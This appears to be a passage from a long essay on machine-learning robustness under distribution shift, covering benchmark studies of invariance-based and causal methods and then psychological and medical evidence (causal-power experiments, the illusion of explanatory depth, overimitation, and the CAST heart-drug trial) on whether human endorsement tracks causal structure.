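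Human understanding is one possible source of such knowledge, along with controlled experiments and physical laws, but it is useful only where it is correct. Removing the color from photographs of skin would protect a classifier from differences between cameras, but it would also hide one of the signs doctors use to recognize melanoma.

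## How invariance-based methods have done in tests

Before 2020, researchers usually tested each new method for handling distribution shift on their own choice of datasets and settings, so published results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did about as well as the specialized methods or better. Researchers have since disagreed about whether this result counts against the methods or the tests.

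### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software for running such comparisons. It includes seven collections of images, each divided into domains. One is divided into photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has the wildlife pictures of Beery and colleagues, divided by camera site. For each collection, they hid each domain in turn, trained networks on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods, including IRM, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

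Their version of ERM had a higher average accuracy than the best results in earlier papers:

| Collection | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by different angles | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Photographs from four older datasets (VLCS) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office and household objects (Office-Home) | 65.5% | 67.5% |

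These differences alone don't show that the specialized methods are useless, because for most collections Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than earlier papers had and varied the training pictures by cropping them and changing their colors. Their comparison of all nine methods is better evidence, since every method had the same networks, the same varied pictures and the same 20 random attempts at finding good settings. No specialized method consistently beat ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, not to better algorithms.

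Choosing the settings is hard because a developer has no labeled data from the hidden domain. Suppose that on Colored MNIST, which is also in DomainBed, one setting of IRM produces a rule based on shape and another produces a rule based on color. On fresh pictures from the training domains, the color rule scores 85% on average and the shape rule 75%, so a developer who keeps the more accurate rule will keep the color rule. Training on one of the two domains and testing on the other doesn't help, since the color rule still scores at least 80%. Only accuracy in the test domain, where color usually misleads, would favor the shape rule.

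Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran a version in which they chose settings by accuracy in the test domain, but they don't consider it a valid benchmark. They argue that a method is incomplete until it comes with a procedure for choosing its settings. Lacking such a procedure is a serious problem for invariance-based methods in particular, because choosing the settings that perform best can undo the invariance that training was meant to enforce.

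Later comparisons have mostly agreed with DomainBed. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, report that methods based on invariance still don't consistently beat ERM. Ensembles, which combine several networks or average their parameters, do beat it by a large margin, though they aren't designed to find causes. Vuong and colleagues attribute the failure of invariance-based methods to theories that assume many training domains or very diverse ones. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms learned features that were invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones.

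Benchmark scores have risen considerably since 2020, mainly for methods that start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that the rise may come from better pretraining rather than better methods. Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar, since sketches are not really a new domain for a network pretrained on thousands of them, even if the benchmark leaves sketches out of its training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore proposes training from scratch, or at least pretraining without labels, and testing on several held-out domains at once.

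### Accuracy on the line

A finding published the year after DomainBed made unstable correlations look less important still. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured the accuracy of many models both under the training conditions and under different ones. Their tasks included recognizing everyday objects, classifying satellite images and identifying animals in wildlife pictures. Models that were more accurate under the training conditions were usually more accurate under the new ones too, and the relation was so regular that the models lay close to a straight line on a graph. In symbols, there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that

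$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))\right| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 61%.

If this held for every shift, the model that did best in training would also do best elsewhere. But a line of this kind describes how models rank, and a model can keep its rank while relying heavily on an unstable correlation. Many researchers nevertheless took the pattern as evidence that harmful unstable correlations are rare in practice.

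A variant of Colored MNIST makes this clear. Suppose that shape gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere, that color gives it 85% of the time in training and a fraction $c$ of the time in the new environment, and that each model follows color on a random fraction $q$ of the pictures and shape on the rest. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}} = 0.75 + 0.10\,q, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{out}} = 0.75 + (c - 0.75)\,q.$$

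If $c$ is 0.80, a model that uses only color scores 85% in training and 80% in the new environment, while a model that uses only shape scores 75% in both. Models that were more accurate in training are still more accurate after the shift, even though any loss of accuracy comes from relying on color. The trend reverses when $c$ is below 0.75, because color is then less useful than shape. If $c$ is 0.10, for example, the color model scores 10%. So a rising line shows that whatever helped in training still helped, but it doesn't show that the models avoided unstable features.

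The line also has exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models that were more accurate under the training conditions did worse under new ones. These cases occurred in a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals and in four of five other datasets, whereas an earlier large study had found none. On these datasets, a developer who chose the model with the highest accuracy under the training conditions would sometimes choose badly.

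*OoD-Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of shift that earlier benchmarks had mixed. In a diversity shift, the new domain has inputs of a type that did not occur in training, such as sketches when the training data were all photographs. In a correlation shift, an association between some feature and the label weakens or reverses, as happens with color in Colored MNIST. Most research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that, apart from Colored MNIST, the domains in their benchmark DomainBed probably differ in how the images look but not in how they relate to labels. Such data contain few of the unstable correlations that invariance-based methods are designed to remove.

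### Sixteen tasks with features sorted by cause

IRM may fail to beat ERM because it doesn't find the causes, or because using the causes doesn't improve prediction in new domains. To separate these explanations, Nastl and Hardt used data in which every feature has a name, such as age or education, and chose the causal features themselves from existing research. They took 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including predicting who votes, who receives food stamps and which patients die in the hospital. Other researchers had already divided each dataset into domains to study distribution shift.

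They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set of arguably causal features also included features that might both affect the target and be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it. They called a feature anti-causal only if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner.

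In the diabetes task, the domains were groups of people who identified with different races, and there were 25 features:

| Group | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status | 4 |
| Arguably causal | The four above, plus obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking and others | 17 |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance and others | 6 |

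The middle group is needed for features like diet. A poor diet raises the risk of diabetes, but people who learn that they have diabetes also have a reason to eat better. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for their main results, using many kinds of learning algorithm. For each set of features, they selected the models with the best accuracy in the training domains, without using the new domain, and compared them. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in the training domains and the new domain, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the strictly causal ones did worst. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than give the most common answer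 every time.

Models that used only causal features were less accurate, and they did not make up for it by losing less accuracy under new conditions. In seven tasks, they lost significantly more accuracy than models that used every feature. They lost less in one task, predicting deaths in the hospital, and only because they always predicted the majority outcome. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models with the arguably causal features lost about as much accuracy as models with all features.

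Not all of the fall in accuracy comes from unstable correlations. If 12% of people in the training domains have diabetes and 17% of people in the new domain do, a rule that always answers "no" is right 88% of the time in training and 83% in the new domain. Its accuracy falls five points even though it uses no features. A causal model can also lose accuracy when the outcome becomes less predictable, so the size of the fall is a rather crude measure of stability.

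The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better in the training domains than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. High blood pressure, for example, may help little in predicting diabetes by itself but more when combined with a person's weight and age. How well a feature predicts on its own is therefore a poor guide to whether a model should include it.

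Nastl and Hardt could test IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on eight tasks, and none did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of inputs for stability, selected any inputs as causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm that looks for causes classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

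The study's main weakness is that some features were probably sorted wrongly. Nastl and Hardt therefore removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether students answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, which almost certainly affects whether a student gets it right. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this exception, but it doesn't support the case for causal features.

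They say their findings "don't contradict the theory", since datasets like theirs are unlikely to meet the conditions of the worst-case theorem. They also note that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

They suggest an explanation for why models that use all features succeed. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain combination of features have diabetes, and that this is true in every domain. The best yes-or-no answer for such people is "no", however common the combination is. If domains differ only in how many people have each combination, the best rule for one domain is the best for all of them, and it should use every useful feature. A wide range of social and medical data might come close to meeting this condition.

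The study is strong evidence against dropping every input that isn't a cause. It is weaker evidence about methods that experts endorse, because experts supplied the causal facts but a fixed rule used them to choose the inputs. A doctor assessing someone for diabetes would not ignore blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt think it is now up to proponents of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. The two candidates they mention are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

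### Which tests can reveal an unstable correlation

The most direct reply is that such benchmarks could hardly have shown a benefit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on unstable features. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the color example above, this means $c$ must fall below 0.75.

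When a shift meets the conditions, accuracy on the line disappears. A strong line therefore suggests that a benchmark can't be used to distinguish a stable model from one that relies on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they examined, which included several from DomainBed. They also list a few well-specified benchmarks, and suggest looking for more in natural interventions such as a pandemic, where many circumstances change at once for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

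Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of the danger. Researchers trained a model to find collapsed lungs in chest images, but many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any new hospital whose images include treated patients, but it could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A benchmark made from ordinary hospital archives might never reveal this.

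Averaging over domains can hide such failures even when a benchmark contains the right shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that in experiments on Colored MNIST, ERM still had a large accuracy gap between the worst domain and the typical one after a training domain where color was mostly right was added. The gap was much smaller when the added domain had mostly reversed colors. So ERM can look robust or fragile on the same task, depending on whether the training data include a reversal.

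This critique removes much of the evidence against invariance-based methods but adds none in their favor. If color still matches the label 80% of the time at the next hospital, the color rule really is more accurate there, so a benchmark that scores it higher is correct for that hospital. Whether the benchmark is misspecified depends on what someone wants to learn from it. It may predict average performance under common shifts quite well but not performance under rare shifts in which a correlation reverses, and the same could be true of Nastl and Hardt's results.

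Researchers who discard every benchmark on which ordinary training looks good also risk circular reasoning. But the conditions don't guarantee that another method will win. Colored MNIST has a strong reversal, yet IRM scored only 50% on it in experiments by Kaur and colleagues. How often real shifts resemble that reversal is an empirical question that an audit of existing benchmarks can't answer.

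### Subsets where better models do worse

A second paper looks for harmful correlations inside the benchmarks that seemed to lack them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets. They recorded which test examples each model got right, then searched for a subset $s$ of a given size $S$ that makes the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy as low as possible:

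$$\min_{s} \; \text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{in}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s| = S.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}$ lists each model's accuracy on the chosen examples from the new domain. The number of possible subsets is enormous, so the paper's method, OODSelect, gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

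They found subsets with a clearly negative correlation, of $-0.3$ or lower, in every dataset:

| Test data | Examples in the new domain | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from four datasets (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
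| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife pictures | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86. For the overall trend to rise while the trend on 77% of the images falls, accuracy on the other 23% must rise by more than three points for every point lost on the 77%. The overall trend can therefore hide a slow decline on most images if better models improve quickly on the rest.

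Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the models' answers. This would normally be a reason for suspicion, because a search through so many possible subsets can find a negative trend among almost any fixed group of models. To guard against this, they used some models to choose the subset and different ones to measure the correlation. The negative trend persisted in the second group, where it should have vanished if it had come from chance patterns in the first group's mistakes. It also persisted, though more weakly, when the two groups contained different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive trend of the full data, so the reversal does not come from having fewer examples.

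These checks are good evidence that the reversals are real features of the examples and of the way such models learn. It is less certain that unstable correlations explain them. Wrong labels could also produce reversals, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested the examples that models most often got wrong and found a correlation near zero, which they take to rule out label noise and general difficulty. But that test concerns a different set of examples, and wrong labels could still account for part of a smaller subset, though they could hardly account for 77% of the chest X-rays. The proportion of healthy images was almost the same in the X-ray subset as in the full data, so a change in the mix of labels doesn't explain the result.

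A description of the selected examples would make the explanation more convincing and would let a hospital recognize such cases in advance. In the wildlife pictures, the selected images tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones showed animals in the center of the frame in daylight. In the chest X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% overall. This difference is real but small, and it would not help much in deciding which patients to worry about. Automatic descriptions of the other image subsets were inconsistent.

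Even though its subsets were chosen with the answers already known, OODSelect shows that a good average in a new domain can coexist with worse results for many of the people in it. It can't show how common such people will be at another hospital, because nobody chose a subset by a written rule and then tested that rule on new patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues leave the design of methods that do better on these subsets to future work, so it isn't known whether causal features would help there.

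### How many labeled cases it takes

Most of these tests assume that a developer has no labeled data from the new domain. In practice, a hospital could often diagnose a few patients and check the model against them. Kostin and colleagues asked when causal knowledge adds to what a developer can learn from those few cases.

They keep a list of candidate rules, each trained on the plentiful old data with a different subset of features, and use the new cases to choose among them. Causal knowledge shortens the list. The procedure splits the new cases into two halves. It fits a fresh rule to the first half and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from that rule's. With the second half, it combines the surviving candidates into an average rule, discards those far from the average, and repeats until it has no more to discard. If no candidate survives the first step, it returns the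 fresh rule.

For linear rules and unlimited old data, they prove that with high probability

$$\text{excess error} \;\leq\; \min\left\{\, C\,\frac{d}{n},\;\; \epsilon^{*} + \Delta_{\max} \right\},$$

where excess error is the error above that of the best possible linear rule in the new domain. There are $d$ features and $n$ new labeled cases, $C$ is a constant, and $\epsilon^{*}$ is the excess error of the best candidate. The term $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap in error between that candidate and another one that $n$ cases are too few to rule out. The first part of the bound means that the procedure does about as well as training on the new cases alone, so bad causal knowledge does little harm. The second part can be much smaller if one of the candidates is good and the rest are clearly worse. The guarantee begins only when $n$ is somewhat larger than the number of features.

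A short calculation shows why the gap between candidates decides how many cases are enough. Let $g$ be the better of two rules, and suppose that it is the best possible one, so that $Y = g + \varepsilon$ with unpredictable noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The other rule, $f$, has an extra squared error on each patient of

$$(Y - f)^2 - (Y - g)^2 = (g - f)^2 + 2\varepsilon(g - f).$$

The average of this is the gap, $\Delta$. Most of the random variation comes from the last term, which has variance $4\sigma^2\Delta$. Over $n$ patients, the typical random error in the measured gap is therefore $2\sigma\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ once $n$ exceeds $4\sigma^2/\Delta$. Halving the gap doubles the number of patients needed. If both rules are far from the best one, their predictions can differ greatly even when their errors are similar. The noise then does not shrink with the gap,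 and the number of patients needed can grow as $1/\Delta^2$.

Kostin and colleagues put numbers on their skin-cancer example, using two causes, two symptoms and noise terms that all have variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount $t$, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. The errors in the new population are:

| Features used | Mean squared error |
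|---|---|
| First cause only | $2 + t^2$ |
| Both causes | $1$ |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $1/2$ |
| All four features | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

Using every variable is best for small shifts, and adding only the stable symptom to the causes is best for larger ones. At $t = 1$, the gap between these two rules is 1/18. At $t = 3$ it is 5/6, so by the calculation above, telling the rules apart takes about one-fifteenth as many patients.

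The row with one cause shows a risk in being cautious about what counts as a cause. If the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns only that one. It is a true cause, but the error of a rule that uses it alone grows without limit as the other cause shifts further.

In simulations of this model, the value of causal knowledge depended on the size of the shift. With small shifts, the procedure used all the features whether it started from a short list or a long one. With very large shifts, the unstable rules were so bad that four labeled cases were enough to reject them, even when the list contained all 16 subsets of features. Causal knowledge helped most with moderate shifts. There, with four cases, the procedure did worse than the stable rule, and longer lists generally led to larger errors. With eight cases, most of this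 disadvantage disappeared.

Kostin and colleagues also ran the procedure on real data and report that the results support the theory. One experiment used sensor readings from the light tunnel that Gamella and colleagues had used to test causal representation learning. The training domains were three settings of the tunnel, and the new domain was an unseen intervention. The list contained the subsets of features that had been stable in training. The other experiment predicted the activity of one human gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the nine, probably because many unmeasured factors influence the genes, so Kostin and colleagues put all 512 possible rules on the list. Because no causal knowledge went into that list, any success with the genes came from the selection procedure and the new labeled cases.

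## Whether human endorsement tracks causal structure

People can doubt that storks bring babies without seeing records from a second continent. The argument for endorsed methods assumes that people can make such judgments widely and reliably, so that their approval of a method suggests it rests on causes. Psychologists have found some support for this in how people estimate the strength of causes. The evidence on how well people judge explanations is less favorable, and medicine has a long history of endorsed mechanisms that misled the doctors who relied on them.

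### Causal power

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed that people who see two things vary together try to infer how strongly one produces the other. She calls this strength causal power and defines it as the probability that a cause, when present, produces the effect. It cannot be observed directly because other causes may also produce the effect in the same cases.

Suppose that the other causes occur and act independently of the candidate cause $c$. Let $q$ be the power of $c$, and let $P(e \mid \neg c)$ be how often the effect $e$ occurs without it. When $c$ is present, the effect occurs if either $c$ or something else produces it, so

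$$P(e \mid c) = q + P(e \mid \neg c) - q\,P(e \mid \neg c).$$

Solving for the power gives

$$q = \frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \neg c)}{1 - P(e \mid \neg c)}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the two rates. The denominator is the share of cases in which the effect would not have happened without the cause, the only cases where the cause can make a difference.

One dataset in *Learning about causal relations that change over time* has an effect that occurs in 1 case out of 6 without the cause and 5 out of 6 with it. The difference is 0.67, and the power is 0.67/0.83 = 0.80. The power is the more useful number. Suppose the cause is exposure to a toxin, and half of the unexposed people in a second town have the same symptoms for other reasons. If exposure works as before, it produces symptoms in 80% of the people who would otherwise have been well, so 90% of exposed people will have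 symptoms. Adding the old difference of 0.67 to the new base rate would give 117%, which is impossible. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that keeps the odds ratio constant, would give 96%. In her essay *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, Cheng criticizes logistic regression for not assuming that the cause works the same way everywhere, and asks whether AI methods would benefit from that assumption.

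Cheng calls this sameness causal invariance. People need not believe that it always holds. Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022), in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration*, describe it as a goal that guides when people revise their beliefs. In their example, someone who thinks that dietary fiber protects against metabolic disease finds that whole fruit lowers blood sugar, but that juice with the same amount of fiber does not. The mismatch leads them to look for a better description of the cause. The benefit turns out to come from intact cell walls, which slow the release of sugar into the gut. The revised belief covers both fruit and juice, and predicts that apple sauce will be worse than apples. If people regularly reasoned like this, their approval would be good evidence that a method relies on something stable.

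### Experiments on causal judgment

The theory makes a testable prediction about preventive causes. It defines the power of such a cause as the fall in the effect's rate divided by the rate without the cause. Suppose all 8 people in a control group have headaches, compared with 6 of 8 people who took a drug. The drug has prevented a quarter of the headaches. In a trial of another drug, 4 of 8 controls and 2 of 8 treated people have headaches, so that drug has prevented half of them. The difference between the groups is 25 percentage points in both trials, so people who judge by the difference alone should rate the drugs equally.

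A second paper, *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003), tested such predictions. In it, 57 students judged how well vaccines protected rats from a disease, and 52 others judged how strongly rays made viruses mutate. Each student went through 15 sets of 16 laboratory records and rated each vaccine or ray from 0 to 100. Other psychologists, including Lober and Shanks, had argued that people's ratings don't fit the theory. For example, people tend to give a candidate cause more credit when the effect is common, even if the candidate makes it no more common (outcome-density bias). Buehner and colleagues concluded from further tests that the departures from the theory came from students misperceiving the records and from other artifacts of the procedure, not from the way people infer causes.

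That is a better defense of Cheng's theory than of the premise. A doctor who overrates a treatment because most patients recover will endorse the wrong treatment, whether the doctor misperceived the cases or reasoned badly about them.

Park and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only whether people understood the outcome as an amount or as a yes-or-no event. If two causes each act as they would alone, amounts add up, as when two lamps of 1,000 lumens give 2,000 together, while yes-or-no outcomes follow the formula for causal power. Adults' judgments followed the appropriate rule for each without instruction. Woodward adds in *Invariance* that people in experiments by Tania Lombrozo and her colleagues rated a relation as more strongly causal when it held across a wider range of background conditions.

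There is also evidence that people reason badly about causal diagrams. In the toxin example, exposure affects the symptom reading only through the illness, so someone who already knows how severe a patient's illness is learns nothing more about the reading from the patient's exposure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgments violate this rule even in diagrams with only three variables. According to *Neural correlates of causal power judgments* (Cummins, 2014), estimates of causal strength typically diverge from the statistical ideal because beliefs about the underlying mechanism strongly influence them. Such beliefs may improve a judgment, but only if they are correct.

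I would be a mistake to read too much into either set of results, because the experimenters had already done much of the work.

The experiments gave people a named candidate cause and a record of every case. Cheng explicitly leaves open how people pick candidates from the indefinitely many ways of describing a situation. Someone who has to decide whether to approve a method for reading chest scans must first pick the candidates.

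### Intervening and explaining

People can run experiments as well as estimate causal strengths from records. For example, they can crop the landscape out of a photograph, move the coin in a game or change one ingredient in a recipe. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this, so a stable rule and an unstable one can fit the data equally well even when a single experiment would distinguish them. People can also share what they find, so one person's experiment can inform the judgment of many others.

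*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique worked are better placed to adapt it when conditions change, such as when a material runs out or an old tool has to do a new job. Generations of cooks have prepared manioc, a root that can be poisonous, without understanding what the steps are for, and this works as long as the situation stays the same.

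This is a sound argument for knowing the reason, but it doesn't show that people who approve a method usually know it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people rated themselves lower once they had tried to explain. This overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

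Regression to the mean may explain some of the fall, since unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by lower ones whatever happens in between. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, regression also explains part of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much it explains. Regression probably does not explain all of the illusion of explanatory depth, because people overrated their understanding of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of capital cities, movie plots or cooking procedures, where regression should also occur.

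Endorsing a method means judging its steps, so it matters whether the person understands the mechanism or only the procedure. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. A reviewer could likewise follow every instruction in a diagnostic procedure and approve it without knowing why any of them helps.

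Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is also a partial remedy, since writing out the causal chain made people more modest about their understanding. Endorsement is therefore worth more from someone who has had to explain each step than from someone who has only read the steps and agreed with them.

### Copying steps that do nothing

In a study reported in 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten had chimpanzees and children aged 3 to 4 watch someone take a reward from a puzzle box. Some of the demonstrator's actions helped to open the box and others did nothing. When the box was transparent and the effect of each action was visible, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless ones. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes how the children copied both kinds, which psychologists call overimitation.

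*Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) placed a puzzle box among the public activities at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every useless action, although they didn't know they were in an experiment and nobody had pressed them to copy.

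One explanation for overimitation is that children think the useless actions are necessary, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls causal confusion. Another is that people copy for social reasons, much as they clink glasses before drinking. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* notes that people overimitate less under time pressure, which suggests that they at least suspect which actions they can drop. It also warns that an action may look useless to the experimenter who designed the box but not to someone seeing the box for the first time.

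Neither explanation gives the premise much support. People who are confused approve steps because they are wrong about causes, and people who are following a custom aren't judging causes at all.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-meter track, with a weight on each of its four spokes that could slide toward the hub or the rim. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub, because closer weights make it easier to spin, and on how they are balanced, because placing them off balance in the right direction gives it a better start.

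University students in France worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and then the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds. Average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got an average of 4.60 right and the fifth got 4.47.

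In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to speed, although sharing explanations is supposed to be one of the advantages people have over blind selection. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one that covered a single factor, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students with a one-factor theory understood that factor better than students with no theory, but they understood the other factor worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

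Critics have concentrated on the test of understanding. François Osiurak's team noticed that it offered a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that a student who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote new tests without that option. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) found that understanding did improve along with speed.

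Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 participants. They scored the written theories from 0 to 4. The scores rose over the first four generations and correlated with wheel speed. Results on the test with pairs of wheels were not related to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues conclude that this test measures the wrong skill, since participants practice building wheels and then have to compare them. They left the fifth generation out of the analysis of theory scores, and attribute its worse theories to participants being less motivated because they knew nobody would read them. That is plausible, but they did not measure motivation separately.

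The replications are good evidence that the students learned something about the wheel, but they don't show that this understanding made the wheel faster, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also has a better example from which to form a theory. Outside the laboratory, interviews with skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers who depend on their bows for food, showed that they understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom, so the quality of a bow is weak evidence that its maker understands why it works.

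The French and Swedish students worked with one wheel on one track throughout, so their results concern how people improve a device in familiar conditions. A follow-up experiment that changed the slope or the wheel would be more important for the argument about distribution shift, because it would test whether students with good theories adapted faster than those who had only inherited good settings.

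### Heart drugs and the CAST trial

Medicine is a harder test than wheels, because the people who endorse a treatment are experts and trials sometimes show that they were wrong. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which one of its main chambers contracts before it has filled. These beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, because they had a plausible mechanism by which the drugs would save lives.

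The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that reasoning. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack, 755 received one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, report that 4.5% of patients on these drugs died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo, or about one additional death for every 30 patients treated.

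The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but wrong to treat this as enough to prevent deaths. The drugs also had some other, harmful effect on damaged hearts, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scars and a poor blood supply left by the heart attack. The extra beats may also have been partly a marker of damage, in which case suppressing them would have done little good even without the harmful effect. CAST can't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that an accurate account of one causal pathway can lead to a fatal recommendation if it omits another.

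According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman argues that drug companies' financial interests heavily distorted the research, so the case gives no good reason to trust statistics over mechanisms in general. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanisms, but it gives more reason to doubt human endorsement, because expert approval partly reflected who was paying.

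Later guidelines also extended the trial's warning from people who had survived heart attacks to people with other kinds of structural heart disease, without data on those patients. Doctors still had to extrapolate even though they had a trial. To decide whether the warning applies to a patient with thickened heart muscle but no scar, a cardiologist needs some idea of why the drugs killed people.

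### Does knowing a mechanism license extrapolation?

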